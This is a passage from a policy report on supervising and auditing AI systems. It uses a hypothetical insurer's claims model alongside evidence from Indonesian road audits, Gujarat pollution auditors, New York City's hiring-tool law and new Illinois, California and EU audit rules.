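Limiting loans to a purpose also limited what IFC had to supervise. CAO describes a bank that financed oil, gas and mining as well as small businesses. IFC's early loans to the bank were for general use, so IFC classed them as high-risk and its standards covered the bank's whole portfolio. A later loan was only for small businesses owned by women. IFC classed it as medium-risk, and its terms did not require the bank to apply the standards to oil and mining. This followed IFC's policy and reduced IFC's exposure to risk, but the oil and mining projects were no safer. CAO warned that a bank with few environmental staff might assign those staff to the low-risk loans that IFC was watching.

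The AI Act creates a similar temptation by regulating some uses of AI much more heavily than others. If Pellworth used one system to price health insurance and another to settle home claims, only the health system would be high-risk. An insurer with two people who understood AI would probably put both on the health system. That may be the right choice, since the health system could do more damage, but it isn't evidence that the home-insurance system is safe.

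#### Leverage after payment

CAO found several high-risk investments in which IFC had let the client take essential measures, such as setting up its management system, after receiving the money, when IFC's influence usually declines. In three of the eight loans with a stated purpose, the contract did not allow IFC to demand early repayment if the client used the money for something else.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take the model back, like a lender that has paid out the whole loan. A developer that sells access through an API is more like a lender paying in instalments, because it can stop at any time if it is willing to lose the customer. The regulator has supplied neither money nor model, so its influence over Pellworth depends on its legal powers. If it wants to see tests before Pellworth removes the claims handler, the law has to require them in advance, because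 afterwards Pellworth has little reason to cooperate beyond its legal obligations.

### Audits of Indonesian village roads

SIGAR and CAO describe what went wrong, but their reviews cannot show how much stricter checks would have helped. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment that measured the effect of stricter checks in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The money, typically about $8,800 per village, came from a national programme that the World Bank funded through a loan. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and built the road.

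Government auditors normally inspected about 4% of these projects. After the money had been awarded but before work began, Olken told 283 randomly selected villages that auditors would certainly come. He assigned whole subdistricts together, because officials in one village might become more careful if they knew that auditors were visiting the next. The auditors came and read their findings aloud at open village meetings. Prosecutions were rare, so an official who had stolen money mostly risked public embarrassment and having to give it back.

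To measure the effect, Olken needed an estimate of what each road had really cost. He sent engineers and surveyors who dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate the quantity of materials, asked local suppliers about prices and interviewed villagers about wages. He also built several test roads to find out how much material normally disappears during honest construction. The measure of missing spending was

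missing spending = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a team reported spending 100 million rupiah on a road that the engineers valued at 80 million, the result would be ln(100/80), or about 0.22, which counts as roughly 22% missing.

The promise of an audit reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from a research network that specialises in such experiments. It made this difference even though the agency that did the auditing had a reputation for corruption itself. Olken calculated that the audits were worth their cost.

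Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found anything that would prove theft. In the villages that expected an audit, project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, possibly to make up for what they could no longer steal. An observer who had only the auditors' reports, without the engineers' estimates, would have known very little about the missing money.

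A supervisor could copy much of this design. She could tell a random selection of insurers that inspectors will check a sample of their AI-assisted settlements next year, then have surveyors independently estimate what the repairs should have cost. She could compare these insurers with others that received no warning to find out whether the prospect of an inspection improved settlements. The surveyors would have to visit policyholders in both groups, as Olken's engineers visited villages both with and without a promised audit.

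Software makes some of the work easier. An inspector can give a copy of Pellworth's system the same claim with a different address and see whether the sum changes, whereas she can't rebuild a village road under different conditions. But Pellworth can edit a prompt or install new weights the day after the inspection, while a finished road stays as the builders left it. The inspector would need a record of which version was running when, and some assurance that the copy she tested was the one Pellworth was using.

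The deterrent effect probably carries over less well. A village official who inflates a bill for gravel knows he is doing it and can stop if he expects an inspection. Pellworth doesn't know that its model has learned an outdated discount, so it can't choose to stop, though the threat of an inspection might still persuade it to compare payments with repair costs in each district.

### Monitoring by the people affected

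Villagers who will use a road and can see the workers every day might monitor its construction better than an official from the capital. Many aid organisations have therefore given local people a larger part in checking projects. Local people may also be able to reach places that outsiders can't. In Afghanistan, USAID planned to compare their accounts with four other sources of information.

Olken tested the idea in the same experiment. The village teams already had to explain their spending at public meetings, but usually only 30 to 50 people came, mostly from the village elite. In some villages, he had hundreds of invitations distributed before each meeting. In others, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Villagers returned the forms in a sealed box, and someone read out a summary of the comments at the meeting. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers wrote hundreds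 of comments in each village that received forms.

On average, though, neither method reduced missing spending by a statistically significant amount. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which villagers had a strong personal reason to check because the wages were owed to them. They had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up about three-quarters of the cost. Everybody benefits if the road contains enough gravel, so each villager can leave it to someone else to complain. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out. When village officials did so, they could give the forms to their supporters.

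A later working paper, also called *Monitoring Corruption*, is more favourable to the villagers. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) used Olken's data to examine participation separately in villages with and without a promised audit. They combined the villages that received only invitations with those that also received comment forms. The averages for villages where schools distributed the invitations were as follows.

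| Average missing spending | No promised audit | Promised audit |
|---|---|---|
| No extra participation | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Participation encouraged through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Where no audit was promised, encouraging participation through schools appears to have worked nearly as well as an audit. Adding it to an audit had no further effect. Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that participation alone was almost three times as cost-effective as auditing. They think villagers saw less point in speaking up when they knew auditors were coming. People in villages without an audit were 27% more likely to raise corruption problems at the meetings.

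This result deserves some caution because the analysis divides the original experiment into smaller groups, which makes chance differences more likely, and because distribution through village officials had little effect with or without an audit. Evidence from other places is also mixed. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Björkman and Svensson in which community involvement improved public services, and two others, from 2010 and 2019, that found little support for the idea.

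Pellworth's policyholders are in some ways like the villagers checking their wages. A woman whose roof has blown off cares a great deal about her own payment, and she can compare it with a builder's quote. But she cannot tell that her neighbours are also receiving too little. A consumer group that collected settlement letters from across the district might notice the pattern. Local builders might notice it too, because customers would keep telling them that the insurance money didn't cover the bill.

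If the supervisor wants to hear from policyholders, she should probably write to them directly. Pellworth could send a questionnaire on her behalf, but it might choose its most satisfied customers, as the village officials favoured their supporters. She would also have to explain what the system does, because people cannot complain about an automated decision if they think a person made it. IFC's experience supports this, with one complaint in the years before the audit and 31 in the years after it. CAO takes the rise as a sign that more people knew where to complain, and the figures cannot show that harm increased thirtyfold.

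Local monitoring is less useful when the harm reaches people who don't use the system. If a modified model helps a fraudster in another country, the victim may not know that AI was involved, let alone which company adapted the model. It makes sense to call a meeting about a village road because the road has a fixed location and a known group of users.

The Indonesian villagers could also hold up a road's funding. The programme paid for each road in three instalments, and the team received the second and third only after a village meeting had approved its accounts. Pellworth's customers can complain or change insurer, but they can't block its next decision. A supervisor with the necessary legal powers could create a similar check. For example, Pellworth would have to publish its average settlements and repair costs for each district, and answer any objections, before raising the €2,000 limit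 for payments without a handler.

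## When do third-party audits report the truth?

A company usually chooses and pays the auditor of its accounts, factory or software, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a customer. The Indonesian villages in Olken's experiment, by contrast, had no say in who inspected their roads. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that took the choice of auditor away from polluting plants.

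Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required Gujarat's dirtier plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and wrote a report. The scheme was strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

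Plants paid less for audit reports than it cost to take the measurements. The average price was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were presumably making up at least part of their data. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

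### Four changes to the audit market

The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to submit such audits in two regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules, and the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was the same whatever the auditor reported. The fee was 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings. These back-checks came without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.

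In the second year, the researchers also began to pay auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

difference = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

and averaged the results into a score for each auditor. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

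Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, where the auditors had no reason to expect a check. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

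The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors' readings for particles still bunched just below the limit. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new ones, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The size of this effect is less certain than that of the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

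The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator issued a closure warning or cut off power in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so when a plant was only slightly over. If Pellworth's supervisor never acted on moderate underpayment, an accurate audit might change very little.

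### Which changes can take the credit?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is separate evidence for two of them, one of which is the accuracy bonus. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules and stayed flat at the other plants. Nobody randomised the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing makes the bonus the most likely cause.

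The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Late in the experiment, audit firms with a recently back-checked client reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised somebody might check those plants too. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative.

There is no separate estimate of the effect of random assignment or of the central pool, only an argument that each change depends on the others. If nobody checks auditors' work, they can keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. If back-checks are the only change, auditors can still win customers by being known as lenient. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but a government that adopts only one or two of the changes can't assume it will get the same results.

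Gujarat may have done this. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the regulator changed its rules in January 2015 so that auditors would be randomly assigned and their work double-checked. 3ie's account does not mention the central pool or the accuracy bonus.

### How to audit a claims system

An auditor of Pellworth's system would first settle the scope. The audit should cover the fine-tuned model, its instructions, the claims database, the scaffold, the payments software and the people who approve payments, over a stated period such as January to June.

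She then needs criteria, because an audit compares what the auditor finds with a stated standard. Pellworth could hardly fail a requirement to "settle claims fairly", but it could fail one that average payments in every district be within 5% of independently estimated repair costs, minus the deductions the policy allows. The supervisor should set the most important criteria, since Pellworth probably wouldn't think to write one about districts.

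Ready-made tests can also leave out what matters locally. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for Partnership on AI, describes a standard test of bias in language models that does not cover caste. Evaluators who adapted it for India had to check the questions by hand, translate them into seven languages and have people verify the translations before they could begin testing.

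Access is harder to arrange because Pellworth doesn't control everything the auditor needs. Pellworth can give her claims records, instructions, a history of changes and time with its staff. But the tuned model stays on the host's machines, so the host has to let her run tests there. The model's developer may also hold documents that its contract with Pellworth doesn't oblige it to share.

#### Choosing the claims

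The auditor should draw her sample from the complete register of claims, including rejected ones. Pellworth could leave out awkward cases if it prepared the list.

Suppose 2% of the claims come from the district where the model learned an outdated discount. A simple random sample of 300 claims would include only about six of them. Suppose also that payments there are 15% too low on average, and that the ratio of payment to repair cost varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far the sample average is likely to be from the true one, is

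20 ÷ √6 ≈ 8.2 percentage points

The shortfall is less than twice the standard error, so it could easily be chance. If Pellworth operates in fifty districts, about two would show a shortfall this large by chance. With 30 claims from the district, the standard error falls to about 3.7 points. The shortfall is then four times the standard error, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The auditor therefore has to sample each district separately. To save money, she could first use a computer to compare payments with local builders' prices, then send surveyors only to the districts where payments look low.

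Rare errors require a different calculation. If the system wrongly rejects one claim in a hundred, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one such claim is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If it wrongly rejects one in a thousand, the chance is only about 26%. The auditor also has to recognise the error, so she needs somebody who knows insurance.

#### Testing the system and reporting the results

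Past claims show only how the system treated the cases Pellworth received. To find out how it would treat others, the auditor can test it with invented claims that Pellworth has never seen, including pairs that differ only in the address. She should first run some past claims through her copy of the system and compare the answers with Pellworth's records. If they differ by more than the model's normal variation, she may be testing a version that Pellworth doesn't use.

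Her report should let a second auditor repeat the work. It needs to identify the version she tested, explain how she chose the claims, give the results for each district, and list every failed test and everything Pellworth or the host refused to provide. Policyholders' details and the test cases can go in a confidential annex for the supervisor. A second team could then revalue a fifth of the damaged homes, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings, but it would have to do so before the builders replaced the roofs.

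### Auditing procedures and auditing behaviour

An auditor could examine how Pellworth manages its system instead of checking its claims. Researchers call this a process audit, and a test of the system itself a technology-oriented audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) combines the two under "assurance", a term borrowed from accounting. The paper uses "audit" for a check on outcomes, usually after deployment and often to establish a breach. It uses "assurance" for work that continues throughout a system's life and is meant to help the organisation improve.

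Kim and colleagues' method starts with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage. The assessor then interviews everyone involved, from managers to the people the system affects, and uses a grid of good practices to score both the organisation's procedures and evidence such as test results. Finally, she writes a report recommending improvements. The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The early results were positive, but the researchers ran both trials themselves, and they do not claim to show that better procedures cause better outcomes.

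At Pellworth, a process audit could reveal that nobody had to approve removing the handler, or that engineers changed the system's instructions without retesting it. It would probably miss the underpayments, because even a complete set of policies and test reports might not include a comparison of payments with repair costs by district.

A technology-oriented audit with the right criteria would find the underpayments, but it would describe the system only as it was on the day of the test. The auditor would not learn that Pellworth planned to install a new model the following week without testing it, or that its complaints department closed difficult cases without reading them. She might also test the system's proposals without noticing that the handlers who were supposed to correct them approved nearly everything within seconds.

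Pellworth needs both an examination of its procedures and tests of its settlements against repair costs. If the supervisor can do only one, the tests are the better choice, because orderly procedures are a poor substitute for evidence of what policyholders received. Examining the procedures afterward can help the supervisor understand any errors the tests find and judge whether Pellworth is likely to repeat them.

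Ongoing assurance lets an assessor find problems while they are still cheap to fix. But an assessor who has spent a year helping Pellworth design its checks may be reluctant to report that they don't work. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier researchers who thought auditors could not stay impartial once they were deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. Even so, it would be sensible for someone else to carry out the audit that the supervisor relies on.

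### What the new audit laws require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the yearly audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and examines whether the developer complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls.

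The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the Illinois bill, as passed by both houses, bars any other financial interest between them and forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. These safeguards help, but an auditor with a fixed fee still wants the developer to hire her again next year. Auditors under Gujarat's old scheme falsified their reports even though it limited consecutive audits, a safeguard the Illinois bill lacked.

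The details come from an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the developer follows its plan.

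The Illinois bill's requirements for the audit report are closer to those of a process audit than a test of the model. The report must cover compliance, deviations and internal controls, but the bill doesn't list independent test results among its required contents. A developer with an inadequate plan could therefore pass by following it carefully, much like the Afghan projects that met all their targets. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as examining model risks and mitigations, which might suggest more testing than the bill's list includes.

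It would also be hard for anyone else to check the auditor's work. The bill entitles her to all the materials she reasonably needs, but the developer can make her read them on its premises and restrict her from taking notes or keeping copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's Attorney General also receives the redacted version, but back-checking the audit would require much more than these documents.

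#### Whether downstream companies are covered

The Illinois law would not cover Pellworth even if the company did business there. Its compute threshold is the same as California's, and the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is well below that threshold even after Pellworth's fine-tuning. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also has little to do with underpaid insurance claims.

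The bill is less clear about a large company that fine-tunes a model already above the threshold. It counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning, so the tuned copy could also qualify as a frontier model. But the bill defines a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model using that much computing power. This most naturally means the company that did the original training, though a large bank or insurer with a tuned model would probably want a lawyer to confirm it.

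#### California and the European Union

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Its governor signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organisations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A March 2026 draft of the bill also included a ban on conflicts of interest and a procedure for reporting misconduct, according to an automated summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

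The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of an earlier draft of SB 813 that the state had never enacted an independent audit requirement. The new laws don't appear to change this. SB 813 concerns AI systems as well as models, so a company like Pellworth could presumably volunteer for an assessment. The company would choose the assessor and, unless the state decided otherwise, pay for the work.

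An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a reason to volunteer for certification. If somebody sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. The summary of the final law contains no such presumption. Leaving it out may be better, because it would have given companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as Gujarat's plants did.

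Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. That Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The first reports appeared in late 2024. Each gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, so readers can compare platforms and follow them from year to year. But readers can't tell from an opinion how strict the auditor was. Gujarat's regulator had audit reports for every year, but back-checks were needed to measure how many of the readings were false.

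| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer | The platform |
| Who pays | The plant | Central pool | The developer | The platform |
| Can pay depend on the findings? | Yes, in practice | No; a bonus for accuracy in year two | No | No |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's measurements? | No | Yes, 20% of them | Not required | Not required |

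Illinois and the EU have dealt with the most blatant conflict of interest, paying auditors for a favourable result, but they still let companies choose their auditors. Their audit rules also apply mainly to the largest developers and platforms. New York City's law on hiring software is a rare rule that requires companies using AI to get an audit. An insurance supervisor who wanted an audit from Pellworth would have to rely on her existing powers.

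### Cost and the supply of auditors

Audits cost more under random assignment. In Gujarat the fee nearly doubled, from about 24,000 rupees to 45,000. But Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, more than the increase in the fee. Most of the extra money therefore paid for work that the old fee had never covered. They put the total cost of the reforms at around $1,300 per plant and the benefits from lower pollution at $7,300, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

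The new rules didn't cause a shortage of auditors either. In both years, more certified firms volunteered than the researchers needed, probably because the pay was good. AI auditors may be harder to find, since Gujarat had been certifying pollution auditors for over a decade and they all took the same standard readings. Dias reports that AI assurance can take several months and requires specialised skills, and that access to a closed model alone can cost thousands of dollars. Her brief is mainly about developing countries, but she describes the lack of standards and professional training as a general problem.

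There should be enough auditors for frontier developers because so few companies need one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers safety and security practices at leading AI companies, has contributors from more than two dozen organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, and UL Solutions, which certifies product safety. Some likely auditors already work with developers, so a regulator would have to exclude them from draws for their own clients. That would leave only a handful of names, making the draw less random than Gujarat's, but the developer still couldn't pick the most lenient auditor.

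The shortage is more serious for downstream companies, which number in the thousands. Auditing a small random sample of them each year may deter very little, judging by how much money went missing in the Indonesian villages that faced the usual 4% chance of an audit. A supervisor would do better to reserve full audits for the systems that can do the most damage, such as those that pay or reject claims without a handler, and to select only a few of the rest at random.

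Complex systems also take time to understand. If the auditor changed every year, much of each auditor's fee would go toward learning how Pellworth works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. The supervisor could assign an auditor for three years, pay her from a levy on all insurers, and then draw again.

If even this is too expensive, back-checks may be the cheapest part to keep, because one competent team can check the work of many auditors. University researchers could do it, as long as they don't compete for the same contracts. But if Pellworth can still choose its auditor, back-checks will probably deter false reports only if auditors who fail them lose future work. A registry like California's could make that possible if the state used back-check results to decide who stays on it.

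## What expertise does an oversight body need?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers in the city to get a yearly bias audit of any automated tool that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the law was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

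The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. For each group she calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of one group and 20% of another, the second group's ratio is 0.67 (20% divided by 30%). According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance templates, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination in the United States, but the law doesn't require an employer to act on it. If the two groups are the same size and the auditor mistakenly divides by the average selection rate, 25%, the ratio becomes 0.8 and the warning disappears. A reviewer of the published summary would have to know the formula and redo the calculation to notice the mistake.

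In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on the department's first two years of enforcing the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff went through the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had published what they should, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain. (Their employer, DCI, sells bias audits.)

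The 17 cases don't show that about half of New York's employers break the law, because they are unconfirmed potential violations and one company may account for several of them. The sample also excluded any employer that ignored the law and published nothing, because researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 companies as having published an audit.

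### Why the department missed violations

The department had a formal enforcement workbook for such reviews and an arrangement with the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help. DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department also acknowledged having little technical expertise of its own.

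Lack of skill is therefore only part of the explanation. A reviewer with no statistical training might not spot a wrong denominator, but with a good checklist she would at least know to check it. Better training might have achieved little if reviewers still didn't use the workbook. But reviewers need some technical knowledge to realise that a question is beyond them, which may be one reason they so rarely contacted the technology office.

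Under the department's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several is not covered and does not have to publish anything. A lawyer can explain this test, but someone has to compare the scores with the hiring decisions to check the employer's account. If recruiters interviewed almost everyone who scored above 80 and nobody who scored below, the score clearly counted for more than the other factors. *Null Compliance* warns lawmakers to think carefully about how much discretion they give the companies they regulate.

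The department relied mainly on complaints, and RiskTemplate reports that the department received two in two years. To check how complaints were handled, the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's general helpline. Three reached the department. Operators sent eight to the state labour department and told one caller to raise the matter with the employer. Timko and Schmidt add that the system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. Even if the helpline worked perfectly, many violations would go unreported, because applicants who never received the required notice may not know that software scored them.

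### The city's reply and the new staff

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had forced it to work mainly from complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office, check that companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found. This makes its claim about non-compliance less convincing, because an agency that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them.

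The department has since grown quickly. In May 2026, Documented's *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* (2026) reported that the mayor's office had pledged 180 more posts over three years. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) says 71 more posts are planned for the 2027 financial year, on top of a staff of 450. In September the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, announced a Research and Analytics Division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission.

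The rules are changing too. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) mentions an AI enforcement policy statement from three city agencies. The department has also proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability by blaming their technology. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

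It is too early to tell whether the department now reviews bias audits better. The new division also has to work on pricing, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, where the department has been most active. In September it announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, whereas penalties under Local Law 144 are at most $1,500 per violation per day. The Comptroller could best test whether reviews have improved by taking another sample and comparing results again.

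### Lessons from factory auditors

Companies that buy from factories around the world often rely on private auditors to check working conditions there. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when all their members were men, and when the team had visited the supplier before. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, which fits the experience of Gujarat's pollution auditors.

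These are correlations, because nobody assigned auditors to factories at random. Audit firms may have sent their most experienced people to the factories they expected to be worst. Suppliers that paid for their own audits may have been better run. Auditors might find fewer violations on a second visit because the factory had fixed the earlier ones, or because they had become friendly with the managers and stopped looking hard. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as a factory's size or country, but not for those they haven't.

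A higher count is also not necessarily more accurate. The researchers' earlier summary, *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), describes audits by experienced, highly trained auditors and by teams that include women as the most stringent. A stringent auditor may notice faults that others miss, or may report trivial ones that others would let pass. Back-checks like those in Gujarat would help to tell the two apart.

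Still, training and experience probably make some difference, and the study gives an AI supervisor good reason to pay for both. It also raises a doubt about giving Pellworth the same auditor for three years. The supervisor could keep one person who already understands the system and change the rest of the team each year, because newcomers are more likely to ask why the company does things a certain way.

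### Why more inspections can't replace skill

Suppose 5% of companies are in serious breach of the rules and a supervisor inspects 60 companies at random. The chance that she finds at least one breach is

1 − (1 − b × r)ⁿ

where b is the share of companies in breach, r is the chance that an inspector recognises a breach when she visits, and n is the number of inspections. If inspectors miss nothing, r is 1 and the result is

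1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Now suppose they recognise only one breach in 17. The chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.05 ÷ 17)⁶⁰ ≈ 16%

On average, three of the 60 companies will be in breach. Inspectors who recognise one breach in 17 will usually visit all three and find nothing wrong.

The 1 in 17 rate comes from New York and is only an illustration here. The Comptroller's 17 cases were potential violations, and both sets of reviewers worked from published documents instead of inspecting the tools. Nobody has measured how often inspectors recognise a fault in a system like Pellworth's.

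| Inspections | Inspectors recognise every breach | They recognise half | They recognise 1 in 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 53% | 8% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% | 16% |
| 120 | Over 99% | 95% | 30% |

If a supervisor with the weakest inspectors doubled their visits from 60 to 120, her chance of finding a breach would rise from 16% to 30%. If she instead kept to 60 visits and trained the inspectors to recognise half of the breaches, her chance would rise to 78%. To reach 95% through visits alone, she would need just over 1,000.

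The formula probably overstates how likely unskilled inspectors are to find a breach. It assumes that each visit is an independent chance to recognise one, but inspectors tend to repeat their mistakes. A team that never compares payments between districts will miss Pellworth's underpayments and the same fault at every other insurer it visits. A larger programme could then do harm, because the supervisor might take hundreds of clean reports as evidence that insurers are complying.

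Skilled inspectors can't make up for very low coverage. Even a team that recognises every breach it sees has only a 40% chance of finding one during ten random visits.

### The skills needed to inspect an insurer

Suppose the insurance supervisor wants to know whether Pellworth's system settles claims fairly. Her team first needs an insurance expert who can say which deductions the policy allows, what a new roof costs in each district, and whether a cheap repair is good enough. Without one, AI specialists might test whether the system treats men and women alike but never think to check local builders' prices.

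A specialist in model evaluation turns knowledge of an industry into tests, such as pairs of insurance claims that differ only in the address, and works out whether any difference in the results is larger than chance would explain. The specialist also knows what a test can't show. For example, an excellent score on a refusal test doesn't show that a model will handle payments for storm damage correctly.

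The team needs a security specialist to establish that the evidence is genuine. The specialist checks whether the copy being tested matches the system in use, who can change the system's instructions, and whether anyone could have altered the logs afterwards. The specialist also has to protect the data inspectors take away, because criminals could use some of it, such as a file of burglary claims.

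Much of the remaining work is ordinary investigation. An experienced investigator chooses the files herself, speaks to claims handlers without their managers in the room, and asks to see the system process a claim she has brought. At Pellworth, a handler might mention that a cheap local repair firm closed some time ago. The evaluator's tests could show that the model's payouts are lower in that district, but the handler's remark would explain why.

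A lawyer works out which records the supervisor can demand from Pellworth and from the host that runs its model, and whether the findings would support an order to recalculate old settlements. The lawyer should be involved before the tests begin, because a court may reject evidence that the team had no power to collect.

These needn't be five different people. Most insurance supervisors already employ lawyers, investigators and people who understand claims, but they are more likely to lack the evaluator and the security specialist. A new AI agency would probably have staff who can test a model but don't know what a fair settlement looks like. For companies that already have a sectoral supervisor, adding two kinds of specialist to the existing team seems easier than teaching a new agency about insurance, banking and medicine.

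EU law partly covers this range of skills. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. It sets no minimum number of staff and doesn't include investigative experience or knowledge of particular industries. Many national authorities weren't ready when the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

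### Hiring specialists or sharing them

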